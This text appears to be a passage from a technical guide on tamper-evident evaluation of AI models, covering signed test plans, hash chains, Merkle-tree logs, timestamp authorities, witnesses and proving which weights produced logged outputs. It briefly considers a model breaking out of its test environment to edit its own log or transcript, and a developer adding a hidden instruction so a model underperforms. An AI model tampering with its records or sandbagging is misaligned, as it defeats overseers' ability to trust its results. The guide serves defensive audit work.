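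The organisers also handled the questions more carefully. They let contributors try their problems only on AI services that promised to retain no data, which excluded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it did not offer this at the time. None of the models in these trials solved any of the ten final problems. Before the test, each contributor wrote a statement describing what was new in the proof, its general strategy and its difficulty.

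About 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, using four categories from "essentially flawless" to rejection. Some still had to ask the editors about the boundaries between categories. An evaluator can reduce such doubts by committing to a few graded examples along with the grading rules.

One system returned nothing for one problem because of a technical failure, so the organisers reported 39 answers instead of 40. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, points out that this is not a 70 percent score for any one system. A plan should also state how the evaluator will combine results across systems or repeated attempts.

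The scoring rule can affect which answers a system submits. *From Solvers to Research* reports that in the third batch, wrong answers could receive negative scores and blank ones received zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one of the five systems declined to answer five problems. If the organisers had removed the penalty after collecting the answers, they would have put that system at a disadvantage for not guessing.

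Accepting the second batch's results requires trusting the organisers, who held the questions and ran the machines. A developer that tests its own model cannot ask for the same trust, so commitments are more useful in that case.

### Changing the plan openly

Even a careful plan may need changes, because evaluators find broken tasks and wrong answer keys after the run starts. The Ramanujan Machine rules let the organisers correct a problem on the challenge website and judge all entries against the corrected version. An evaluation needs a stricter procedure, because a correction made after the first scores are known could favour one result.

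The original plan and its commitment should stay in place. An amendment is a new document that includes the hash of the plan it changes, the new rule, the reason for the change, the number of runs already finished and a statement of whether anyone involved had seen the scores from those runs. Both parties sign it and publish a commitment to it before the next run. The earlier runs stay in the record.

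The final report should give the result under both the original and the amended plan. Suppose the evaluator finds wrong answer keys for six of the 300 tasks, which account for 240 of the 12,000 runs and 22 of the 812 recorded successes. The original plan gives a success rate of 6.8 percent and the amended one 6.7 percent, so readers can see that the correction hardly matters. If the two rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, readers will want to examine the reason for the change closely.

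A fixed plan can also cause a safety test to understate the risk if, halfway through a campaign, the evaluator discovers a prompt that makes the model much better at a dangerous task. The evaluator can finish the planned runs and test the new prompt in a separate campaign with its own plan. If there is no time for both, the evaluator can amend the plan and label the later runs as exploratory. Readers have less reason to distrust a developer's amendment when it makes the developer's own model look more dangerous.

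## Logging runs so that later edits show

Once both parties have signed the plan and drawn the tasks, the harness starts to produce records, perhaps 12,000 over several days. A commitment to each record stops the developer from changing that record, but the developer could still drop a run or replace it with a better one. A log links the records in order, so anyone who holds one short value from it can detect a later change to any of them.

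### A chain of four records

The oldest method is a hash chain. The hash of each entry covers the entry's own record and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

The first entry has nothing before it, so the parties agree on a starting value h0. The hash of the signed plan is a good choice because it ties the whole chain to that plan. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording AI agent runs, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

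Suppose the first four runs of a test for a dangerous ability are logged as fail, pass, fail and fail, and an employee later changes the pass to a fail.

| Entry | Record | Link as first written | Link recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 1: fail | h1 = H(h0, record 1) | Same |
| 2 | Run 2: pass | h2 = H(h1, record 2) | Different, because record 2 changed |
| 3 | Run 3: fail | h3 = H(h2, record 3) | Different, because h2 changed |
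| 4 | Run 4: fail | h4 = H(h3, record 4) | Different, because h3 changed |

A verifier who recomputes the links from h0 finds that entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash. If the employee replaces the stored h2 with the new value, the mismatch moves to entry 3, and correcting h3 moves it to entry 4. Swapping two records, deleting one from the middle or inserting a forged one also breaks the links.

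### Rewriting the chain and cutting off its end

The employee can keep going until there are no more links to correct after h4. The four entries then form a valid chain in which run 2 failed. This requires only write access to the file, and a computer can rebuild a chain of 12,000 short entries in less than a second. Signing the entries doesn't help if the developer holds the signing key, because the developer can sign the new version too.

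Cutting off the end of the log, known as truncation, is even easier. If the developer deletes the last 200 of 12,000 entries, the links in the remaining 11,800 still match because no link depends on later entries. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes the same weakness in logs that store an authentication tag with each entry, since the earlier entries and their tags remain consistent after the cut.

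In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The chain exposed every reordering. It also exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last, where no later event follows to reveal the change. It never exposed a fork, in which the log's owner keeps two versions that begin alike and then differ. Each version is valid on its own, so the test system could detect forks only by checking them against hashes it had already published on a blockchain.

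In all these cases the verifier can check the chain only against itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept within an operator's own systems may make tampering evident, but readers still have to trust the operator. An outsider who had stored the log head (the latest hash and the number of entries) before the employee's edit would notice that h4 had changed, and could detect a truncation from the number of entries.

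### A Merkle tree of eight runs

The outsider has to check a chain link by link. A Merkle tree gives the same protection with much shorter proofs. The best-known rules for building one come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), an experimental internet specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out these rules and notes that the mechanism could log any kind of binary data.

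The logger, the program that keeps the log, hashes each entry to make a leaf. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one value is left:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

```
                    top hash
                 /            \
            N1-4                N5-8
           /    \              /    \
       N1-2      N3-4      N5-6      N7-8
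       /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
      L1  L2    L3  L4    L5  L6    L7  L8
```

Here L3 is the leaf for run 3, and N1-4 is the node above runs 1 to 4. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that distinguish leaves from nodes. Without them, N1-2 would be the hash of the 64 bytes formed by joining L1 and L2. Somebody could present those 64 bytes as a log entry, and its hash would match the tree. A log of eight runs could then pass for a log of four entries that the harness never wrote. A reader would notice these random-looking entries among plain transcripts, but might not notice them in a log of salted commitments. With the prefixes, this forgery would require finding two different inputs with the same hash.

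The number of entries is rarely a power of two. RFC 9162 splits a list at the largest power of two below its length, so a log of six entries has four on the left and two on the right. The prototype that Bindschaedler and colleagues built repeats the last leaf instead, so a log of seven runs has the same top hash as a log of eight in which the seventh run appears twice. The prototype's entries carry sequence numbers, which would reveal the repetition. Still, a developer that writes its own logger should follow the RFC and always store the number of entries with the top hash.

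### Proving that one run is in the log

Suppose the developer opens the record of run 3 to a regulator that already holds the log head for all eight runs. The inclusion proof consists of three hashes, L4, N1-2 and N5-8, which the regulator uses as follows:

1. It hashes the entry for run 3 with the leaf prefix to get L3.
2. It combines L3 with L4 to get N3-4.
3. It combines N1-2 with N3-4 to get N1-4.
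4. It combines N1-4 with N5-8 and compares the result with the top hash it holds.

If the two match, this exact record was the third entry in the log. The regulator learns nothing about the other runs as long as their entries are salted commitments. If the entries were bare pass or fail marks, L4 would reveal whether run 4 passed.

### Proving that the log only grew

An inclusion proof applies to a single version of the log. Suppose an evaluator stored the log head after run 6, and the developer later presents the head after run 8. A consistency proof shows that both versions have the same first six entries in the same order. Here it also takes three hashes: N5-6, N7-8 and N1-4.

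The evaluator first combines N1-4 with N5-6 and checks that the result matches the six-entry top hash it stored. It then combines N5-6 with N7-8 to get N5-8, and N1-4 with N5-8 to get the new top hash. Both top hashes depend on the same N1-4 and N5-6, so the entries beneath them cannot have changed. If the developer had edited run 2 in the meantime, the new tree would need a different N1-4, and no single value would produce both top hashes.

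The evaluator never sees the entries during this check, so it can follow a confidential campaign from day to day without learning any results. After each successful check, it needs to keep only the new log head.

### From eight runs to 12,000

Doubling the length of a log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log with 12,000 entries, the proof needs at most 14 hashes, because 2^14 is 16,384. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 448 bytes. A consistency proof can need one more hash, or 480 bytes in total.

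With a chain, the developer has to supply every link between the record and the latest hash. In a log of 12,000 runs, that is 6,000 hashes on average, or 192 KB, which is still easy to send. The difference matters more if the log has a separate entry for every message and tool call. With 500 entries per run, the log has six million entries, so a proof from the chain averages 96 MB, while one from the tree takes at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes.

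*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) makes the same comparison for a log of 80 million events. A chain might need 800 MB to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while their prototype needed about 3 KB. Their tree differs from the one in RFC 9162 only in how it handles a log that doesn't fill the tree.

Adding an entry to a tree takes slightly more work than adding one to a chain. Crosby and Wallach argue that this advantage disappears as soon as someone audits the log, and that a log nobody audits protects nothing. If a developer knows that nobody will check a log head, it can alter the entries that only that head commits to, undetected. Auditors can save work by checking a random selection of log heads, provided the developer cannot predict which ones they will skip. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype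 added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, including signatures.

Crosby and Wallach also extended the tree so that an auditor can search it without trusting the owner. The harness gives certain entries a label, such as "aborted", and every node above a labelled entry carries the label too. An auditor who asks for all aborted runs receives those entries and a hash for each branch that has no label. The hashes cover the labels, so the developer cannot leave out a labelled run without changing the top hash. This would be a good way to check how a developer handled failed runs in a large campaign, provided the harness labels them correctly.

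### Logs that survive a break-in

An older design protects the log on a machine that has little contact with the outside. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered devices such as electronic wallets, which an attacker might take over between visits to a bank. The device starts with a secret key, A0, that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication tag over the latest hash in the chain. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key:

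A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 and can forge entries from then on. He cannot run the hash backwards to recover the earlier keys, so he cannot forge tags for the first 500 entries. Cryptographers call this forward security. The trusted computer can still check every tag because it can work out all the keys from A0.

Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted computer to notice any deleted entries the next time the two machines communicated. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, objected that the trusted computer would miss entries cut from the end of the log unless it knew how many to expect. Their scheme combines each new entry's tag into a single running tag and erases the separate ones. An intruder who deletes the last few entries cannot remove their tags from the running tag, so the shortened log fails the check.

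In a crash attack, the intruder tampers with the newest entries and then crashes the machine, so the damage looks like an ordinary failure. According to *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019), Blass and Noubir, who first described the attack, showed that every secure log at the time was vulnerable to it.

Forward security gives much less protection against the log's owner. A developer that owns the logging machine can copy A0 before the machine erases it, even if an outside party generated and sent the key. The developer can then derive every later key and rewrite the whole log with valid tags. In a 2006 message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey acknowledged the related limit that such logs work only if the machine can be trusted when it writes them.

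A developer may still want forward-secure keys for its own protection against outside hackers and against a model that might break out of its test environment and try to change the log.

### Where the logger sits

Many evaluations let the model run code, and a model that can write to the folder that holds its transcript can edit the transcript. The logger should therefore run on a separate machine, or at least outside the container that runs the model's code. The harness should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. The model's environment should have no network route to the logger and no password for it.

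The harness can also make mistakes, which a hash chain would preserve. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of coding-agent harnesses, including SWE-agent, with evidence from outside the harness. In some records the harness had dropped something the model wrote, or had stored its own text, such as a timeout message, as if it came from the model. A reader could easily misjudge the model from such a record.

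Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, reports that a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. In another of the *Hearsay* tests, a small program told the model, and wrote in the record, that a failed software test had passed. A check based on the sandbox's list of system calls caught this in all 11 runs where it happened.

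The logger should therefore receive data from more than one place. The server that runs the model can send it a hash of every request and reply, and the sandbox can send it the commands that the model executed. Before closing a run, the logger can compare these with the harness's transcript and record any difference. These checks don't help with a run that somebody launches on other machines that send the logger no data.

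A campaign usually has many runs in progress at once, so their entries arrive mixed together. Bindschaedler and colleagues send all events through a single writer, which gives each one a sequence number and marks those that happened at the same time. Without these marks, a reader might conclude that one event caused another just because it reached the logger first.

### Opening and closing each run

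If the harness logs a run only after scoring it, runs that crash or that an operator stops because they are going badly leave no record. The logger should first write a start entry with the run number, the time, the hash of the manifest and a commitment to the task. The harness should give the model the task only after the logger confirms this entry. When the run ends, the logger should write a closing entry with the hash of the start entry, commitments to the transcript and score, and the reason the run ended.

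Schneier and Kelsey used the same idea for whole log files. Their device notifies the trusted computer of each new log and ends the log with a closing entry. If the setup fails, the device writes an abnormal closing entry with the reason. An attacker therefore cannot delete the whole file and claim it never existed. Ma and Tsudik likewise add opening and closing steps to detect total deletion and sudden stops. For a single run, the opening and closing entries can appear in four combinations.

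| Start entry | Closing entry | How to treat the run |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "Finished" | The score counts |
| Present | "Crashed", "out of budget" or "stopped by operator" | Apply the rule in the signed plan |
| Present | Missing | The developer has to explain the gap |
| Missing | Present | The harness skipped a step, so an auditor should examine the logger |

A crashed harness can't write a closing entry, so the logger should write one when it has received nothing from a run for a set time, such as ten minutes. If the harness repeats the task, the new run gets its own start entry, which identifies the run being replaced.

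Start entries let readers work out how much crashes could have changed the result. Suppose the log has 12,070 start entries because 70 runs crashed and the harness repeated them. The 12,000 completed runs include 812 successes, a rate of 6.8 percent. Counting all 70 crashed runs as successes would raise the rate only to 7.3 percent. Without the start entries, outside readers would not know that any runs had crashed.

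An operator could still stop a run on purpose and call it a crash. This is harder to hide if the logger receives each message as the run proceeds, because the partial transcript shows how far the model had got. If most of the crashes happened when the model was close to success, an auditor should suspect interference. The logger can keep a short hash chain of each run's messages and put the last hash in the run's closing entry. If the run crashes, the logger writes that entry itself. The Merkle tree then needs only two entries per run. For 12,000 runs that makes 24,000 entries, and an inclusion proof takes 15 hashes, compared with 14 for one entry per run.

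### What the logging costs

The best detailed figures for a simple chain come from *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), which presents a small open-source library for recording AI-assisted work. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add it to an ordinary list in memory. Model replies and database searches, however, usually take tens or hundreds of milliseconds each. In a larger test, the library took 38.9 microseconds per event to record 100,000 events and 1.21 seconds to verify them all. At those rates, a campaign with six million events would need about four minutes of computing to record and a little over one minute to verify.

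Bindschaedler and colleagues measured similar overhead, with a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. In both systems, most of the time spent on each event is fixed overhead. Long transcripts take longer to hash, but at the speed of Sigstore's benchmark, a 1 MB transcript adds less than a millisecond.

Nakrani also tested whether the library detects tampering, with 500 random trials each of editing a field, reordering two events, deleting an event and inserting a forged one. Verification flagged all 2,000 changes. Nakrani presents this as a check on the software, since the chain's design already implies the result. The trials did not include cutting off the end of the log or rebuilding the chain after an edit, the two methods that a dishonest owner would most likely use.

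Nakrani acknowledges that somebody who controls the storage could rebuild the whole chain, and leaves remedies, such as regularly sending the latest hash to an independent timestamping service, to future work. AuditWeave also relies on events being recorded honestly. If a harness reports a successful run as a failure, the library will store the false result in a log that passes every check.

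## Getting the time and the log head fixed by outsiders

A developer that holds the only copy of its log can change a run and rebuild the whole log. Readers therefore need someone outside the company to hold the log head, which is only about 40 bytes.

Outsiders can help in two ways without needing to see a transcript. A timestamp authority signs a hash together with the time the hash arrived, which shows that the log head existed by then. A witness stores or countersigns successive log heads, which helps show that the developer gave everyone the same log.

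### What a timestamp authority signs

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the usual timestamp format, which most software calls RFC 3161. Suppose a campaign of 12,000 runs lasts from 1 to 21 September 2026 and the log has two entries per run. At the end of day 9, the log has 10,286 entries. The developer writes the log's name, the number of entries and the top hash into a small file, hashes the file and sends the hash to a timestamping authority. The authority replies with a signed token.

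| Field | In the request | In the token |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | SHA-256 of the log-head file | The same hash |
| Nonce | A large random number (optional) | The same number |
| Policy | The rules the developer wants applied (optional) | The rules the authority applied |
| Serial number | None | A number this authority never uses twice |
| Time | None | 20260909180000Z, meaning 18:00:00 UTC on 9 September 2026 |
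| Accuracy | None | For example, one second (optional) |
| Signature | None | Covers every field above, under a key used only for timestamps |

The developer generates a new nonce for this request, so if somebody on the network sends back an old reply, the nonce will not match and the developer will reject the reply. The standard also requires the developer to check the hash and the signature, and recommends checking that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate. The developer should ask for the certificate with the token and store both, because later readers will need the certificate to check the signature.

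An accuracy of one second means the authority created the token between 17:59:59 and 18:00:01. That margin hardly matters for a daily log head, but it can matter when proving the order of two steps. Suppose one authority, accurate to one second, stamps the developer's commitment to its weights, and another, accurate to two seconds, stamps the opening of the test questions. According to Adams and colleagues, the times prove which came first only if they differ by more than three seconds. Leaving a minute between the steps avoids the problem.

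The authority learns very little. The standard forbids it to examine the hash beyond checking its length and algorithm, or to name the requester in the token. It could not guess the log's contents anyway, because the entries are salted commitments. But it can see the requester's network address and perhaps a customer account, so it may know that a developer stamped something every evening for three weeks. A developer that wants to hide its testing schedule can send a hash every day, using a random value on days without tests.

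### No later than, but perhaps much earlier

A token shows that the hashed content existed by the time in the token, within the stated accuracy, but the content may be older. A developer could hash a transcript from 2024 and get a valid token for September 2026. The authority never sees the transcript, so it would also sign the hash of a fabricated one.

A timestamp also cannot show that the content is the only version. When Peter Todd announced his timestamping service OpenTimestamps in 2016, he gave the example of a dispute over an old chat. Someone who expected the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting logs and later shown only the one that suited him. A developer could do the same with two logs of one campaign.

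### A public random number as the earliest date

To show that a record is not older than it claims, the developer can include a number that nobody knew before a certain time. A public randomness beacon, which the plan may already use to draw the tasks, publishes such numbers. If a record contains the beacon's number from 09:00 and an authority stamps it at 18:00, then

09:00 ≤ time when the record was completed ≤ 18:00 + accuracy

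The hash of a recent Bitcoin block also works, because nobody can predict it. The nonce in a timestamp request does not work, because the developer chooses it and it never becomes part of the record.

In a hash chain, one beacon number gives an earliest date for every later link, because each link depends on all the links before it. The entries in a Merkle tree don't depend on one another, so the harness has to put a recent beacon number in each start entry. The closing entry contains the hash of the start entry, so the same number gives an earliest date for the closing entry too.

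This dates only the bytes that depend on the number. A developer could run a task in August, keep the transcript and put it in a closing entry in September. The developer could paste the new number into the old transcript in seconds.

| Record | Does the number give it an earliest date? |
|---|---|
| Start entry that contains the number | Yes |
| Closing entry that contains the hash of the start entry | Yes |
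| Transcript inside the closing entry | No |
| Transcript that quotes the number | No, because an editor can add the quotation |
| Transcript sampled with a random seed derived from the number | Yes, if an auditor can repeat the run and get the same text |
| Weights, harness code and task texts | No |

For weights, the lack of an earliest possible creation date rarely matters, because a reader wants to know that the developer fixed the weights before seeing the questions. An ordinary timestamp shows this.

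With a beacon number in the morning and a token in the evening, the developer still has nine hours to change a record unnoticed. Hourly tokens would shorten this to about an hour and take only 504 requests over the 21 days.

### How log timestamps exposed WoSign

A forged date was discovered this way in 2016. Certificate authorities, the companies that certify websites' identities, write the starting date into each certificate themselves. Browsers had agreed to reject certificates that used the weak hash function SHA-1 if they were dated 1 January 2016 or later, so an authority could evade the ban by writing an earlier date.

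Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* identified 62 suspect certificates from the Chinese certificate authority WoSign, all dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign normally issued certificates of this type during office hours on working days, with a gap at lunch, but the times on these 62 were scattered over the full 24 hours.

This was only circumstantial evidence, but six of the certificates also contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* explains that WoSign must have had these timestamps before it signed the certificates, since they were part of what it signed. One certificate dated 20 December contained a log timestamp from 18 January. The gap between the two dates was 10 to 28 days for the six certificates. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this kind in total, and the gap was no more than 51 hours in any of the others.

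WoSign at first admitted errors only in those six certificates and in two that an outside researcher had obtained while testing a related service, and insisted that it had issued the others properly in 2015. *WoSign* (Markham, 2016) reported on 7 October that the company now admitted to backdating 64 certificates, some deliberately and others because of bugs, and that its chief executive would lose his post. Google (2016) concluded that WoSign had acted knowingly, to get around the browsers' restrictions.

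The six certificates contained log timestamps because Chrome would not give a site the special display for this type of certificate without them. WoSign had no such reason to include them in its other certificates. An evaluator's plan should likewise require the beacon numbers and outside timestamps, because a developer that intends to cheat will not add them by choice.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

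An honest authority can also lose control of its keys. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012) describes how an intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June 2011. He reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and produced his first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the damage.

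On 28 August, somebody publicly posted a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had missed. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt. In *Operation Black Tulip*, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises the company for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the government.

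DigiNotar's own records could not show how many false certificates existed. All eight certificate servers were compromised, and the logs were generally on the same servers, where Fox-IT found signs of tampering. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but also found serial numbers that did not match any official records. It concluded that a log without suspicious entries did not prove that nothing had happened.

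A similar break-in at a timestamp authority would let the intruder sign tokens for any date in the past. Adams and colleagues warn that once the key is stolen, readers can no longer trust any token signed with it, including genuine ones. They suggest that a record of every token issued could help separate the genuine tokens from the forged ones. The DigiNotar break-in showed that the authority has to keep that record on a different machine. They also suggest getting a second token from another authority, which is easier for a developer to do.

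### Four ways to anchor a log head

| Anchor | What a forger needs | Precision | Cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One timestamp authority | The authority's help or its key | About a second | Free or a small fee | Years, if somebody gets a new timestamp on the old token before its signature expires |
| Several authorities | Help or keys from as many as the reader requires | About a second | One fee for each | The same, but one can fail |
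| Linked timestamps in a newspaper | Changes to printed copies in many places | A day or a week, between printings | Usually a subscription | As long as the copies survive and the hash function is secure |
| Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps | More computing power than the rest of the network | A few hours | Free | As long as people keep the blockchain and the hash function is secure |

Using a single timestamping authority is convenient, and its tokens record the time precisely. But if the authority's key leaks, every token it has signed becomes doubtful, so a developer should use at least two authorities.

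Two authorities with different names may still belong to one company. Mozilla found that WoSign had owned all of StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority, since November 2015 and had denied the change of ownership. After StartCom shut down its website for an upgrade in December, its serial numbers began to show an odd pattern that investigators knew from WoSign's certificates. StartCom also issued two certificates to the payment company Tyro that were dated 20 December, during the shutdown. Markham reports that WoSign's chief executive had approved them. A customer that used both authorities to guard against fraud would have depended on the same person at each. Before choosing two timestamp authorities, a developer should check who owns them and whose servers they use.

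Linked timestamping needs no secret key. The service combines its customers' hashes in a tree, links each tree to the one before and regularly prints the latest value in a newspaper. Haber and Stornetta developed the method and applied for patents on it in 1990. Surety, which later held one of the patents, printed its values in the *New York Times*. To insert a document into last March's records, the service would have to change every value since then, including those printed in newspapers that libraries have kept. Readers still have to rely on the service for the order of events between two printings.

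A hash calendar is a version of this with one leaf for every second, so a leaf's position gives its time. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, and 25 hashes (800 bytes) are enough to link any leaf to the year's top hash.

OpenTimestamps uses the Bitcoin blockchain instead of a newspaper. The developer's software sends a hash to public servers, which combine each second's hashes into a tree. The servers return a provisional proof in about a second and later put one value covering many customers' hashes into a Bitcoin transaction. Because thousands of files can share one transaction, Todd can offer the service free. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reported that he had used it on 750 million files.

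The finished proof is a list of steps, such as adding some bytes and hashing the result, that lead from the file to the header of one Bitcoin block. The servers cannot forge it, because a reader checks the last step against the blockchain. But they can go offline, and until the transaction is confirmed, which takes a few hours, the proof only records which server is supposed to complete it. After that, the developer should run the program's upgrade command and store the complete proof.

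Bitcoin's clock is imprecise. Computers in the network reject a block dated more than two hours ahead of their own clocks, or at or before the median time of the previous 11 blocks. Todd estimates that a block's time is very likely correct to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day, even if a sizeable minority of block producers try to falsify it. This is precise enough to show that a log head existed before the developer published its results three weeks later, but not that the developer committed to its weights ten minutes before it saw the questions.

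Two timestamp authorities and OpenTimestamps are a sensible combination for most campaigns. The authorities give a precise time, and the Bitcoin proof from OpenTimestamps remains if both authorities lose their keys.

### Split views

None of these anchors prevents a split view, in which a developer keeps two logs and shows them to different readers. The developer could record every run in one log, leave the worst runs out of the other, and have both log heads stamped every evening. If it then gave the first log to a regulator and the second to the public, each would see a log that has valid tokens and passes every check.

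If a developer shows two readers different versions of its log, they can expose this by comparing log heads. If both heads cover 10,286 entries but have different top hashes, and the developer signed both, the heads prove that it kept two versions. If the heads cover different numbers of entries, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the developer won't be able to produce. But the readers have to know of each other to make the comparison.

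Witnesses make the comparison routine. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, describes how this works:

1. The developer sends the witness its new signed log head, the size of the last head that the witness countersigned, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the developer's signature, compares the old size with its own records and checks the proof.
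3. If everything matches, the witness stores the new head and returns a countersignature that includes the time.
4. If anything does not match, the witness must refuse. It may keep the request as possible evidence of misbehaviour.

A witness stores only the latest head of each log, so it can serve thousands of logs. It cannot verify that the records are true.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log only grew, but that detecting a split view takes several. Suppose there are N witnesses and readers accept a log head only if M of them have countersigned it. An honest witness will sign only one of two conflicting versions, while a dishonest one may sign both. With f dishonest witnesses, the two versions together can collect at most

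(N − f) + 2f = N + f

countersignatures, and they need 2M. A split view therefore requires at least 2M − N dishonest witnesses. With three witnesses and a rule of two signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. If readers require all three signatures, all three witnesses have to cheat.

This calculation assumes that both versions use the same log name. A witness identifies a log by its name and key, so a developer could register a second log under another name and get honest witnesses to countersign both. The signed plan should therefore state the log's name and public key. The witnesses should also start countersigning before the first run, because a witness has nothing to compare with the first head it sees.

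A developer could also give readers an old log head and claim that the campaign ended there. To rule this out, the log should finish with an entry that closes the campaign, and readers should get the log's latest size from a witness. The protocol doesn't yet have a settled way for outsiders to fetch log heads from witnesses, but its error messages offer a partial solution. A reader can submit the developer's signed head with the old size set to zero. If the witness has already countersigned a head for that log, it will reject the request and return the size of the latest one.

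### Witnesses in use today

Certificate Transparency is the largest working system of public logs. Laurie and colleagues intended browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that was not in a log, which would force authorities to log them all. Anyone can then look for suspicious certificates and audit the logs. Browsers that check log heads usually do so after loading a page, to avoid delaying it. Until they check, an attacker who controls the network can show a victim a false log and block access to the real one. If the log head is countersigned, the browser can check the countersignatures immediately instead of waiting until the page has loaded.

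A log can fail even when its operator is honest. IPng, an independent log operator, had to retire and replace a log in September 2025 after a software bug put wrong data into its tree at two entries. If this happens to an evaluation log, the developer should publish a final head for the damaged log and make that head the first entry in the new one.

Transparency.dev lists Sigstore's public log of signing events among the logs that its first witness network watches. A developer that signs its daily log head through the public Sigstore service therefore adds it to a log that outsiders already watch, but also shows everyone when it signs.

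A later network, ArmoredWitness, consists of 15 small devices kept by different custodians. Transparency.dev acknowledges that one team, TrustFabric, operates all of them, and says the network would be stronger with more independent operators. Readers who distrust TrustFabric should count the 15 devices as one witness in the formula above.

Other services are still at an early stage. In April 2026, Transparency.dev listed a staging witness from TrustFabric, a Google team that was preparing a production version. In June, IPng's *Certificate Transparency* described test and staging witnesses. The operator had tested one of them with 50,000 logs, but its production witness was still under construction. Sigsum, an open-source log system with its own witnesses, is already in use. Its software now supports named policies, which Rudberg (2026) explains in *Named policies for Sigsum*.

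A developer can ask a regulator, a university and an audit firm to run the open-source software instead of waiting for a public network. Building the log also takes little code. Valsorda added one to a small web service in fewer than 500 lines. IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* offers a general standard for signed statements and the receipts that a log issues for them. It was written for software supply chains, but the IETF says it can be applied to other kinds of statements.

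### Twenty-one log heads

In the September campaign, the developer sends each evening's log head to two timestamp authorities and three witnesses. By the end it has 21 log heads, 42 tokens and 63 countersignatures.

Suppose the developer wants to change run 5,000 from a pass to a fail on 25 September. The run took place on day 9, so the edit changes the log heads for days 9 to 21, 13 in all. To convince a reader who checks every day's head and requires evidence from all five outsiders, the developer needs 26 backdated tokens and 39 new countersignatures.

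| Outsider | What it must do to help | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Either authority | Sign 13 tokens with past times, or let somebody steal its key | Thirteen heads lack one of their tokens |
| Any witness | Drop the head it has stored, then countersign 13 conflicting heads with past times | It still holds the original head for day 21, which does not match |

If the developer has planned the fraud from the start, however, it can keep two logs from day 1. Both authorities will honestly stamp both logs every evening, so it needs no help from them. It still has to corrupt all three witnesses, or just one if readers accept two countersignatures out of three. The developer can change a run without anyone's help until that evening's head goes out.

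Requiring all five outsiders to respond every day is unreliable because servers fail. If each outsider independently misses 1 percent of days, the chance that all five respond on all 21 days is only about 35 percent. If one token and two countersignatures a day are enough, the chance rises to about 99 percent. A missed day does limited harm, because the next day's head also covers the missed day's entries, so the developer gets only one extra day to alter them.

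The plan can therefore use the looser rule for the first 20 heads and the strict rule for the last one. The developer keeps resubmitting the last head until both authorities and all three witnesses have signed it, and publishes no results before then. To show two versions of the finished log, a developer would then need all three witnesses to countersign both final heads, even though the daily rule requires only two witnesses.

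## Showing that the committed model produced the logged outputs

Timestamps and witnesses can show that nobody has changed a transcript since the harness logged it, but not which weights produced it. Suppose a developer commits to the weights of model A, runs all 12,000 tasks on a weaker model B, and logs B's answers beside the hash of A's weights. Every hash, inclusion proof and timestamp will still verify, because none of them depends on which weights computed the answers.

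A developer might want to swap in a weaker model when testing for a dangerous ability, or a stronger one when measuring a coding score to advertise. It can also keep the committed model and add a hidden instruction to do badly, or write some of the answers by hand.

Servers can also misrepresent a model by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a comparison of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some matched a reference version only 61 to 72 percent of the time on a rough measure of tool use. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. An evaluation on such a server would log the correct hash for the model, but the logged outputs would misrepresent how the model behaves when served correctly.

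### Why a rerun gives different text

The obvious check is to rerun the test. An auditor loads the committed weights, confirms their hash, enters the logged prompt and compares the new output with the logged one. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so the two outputs should be identical.

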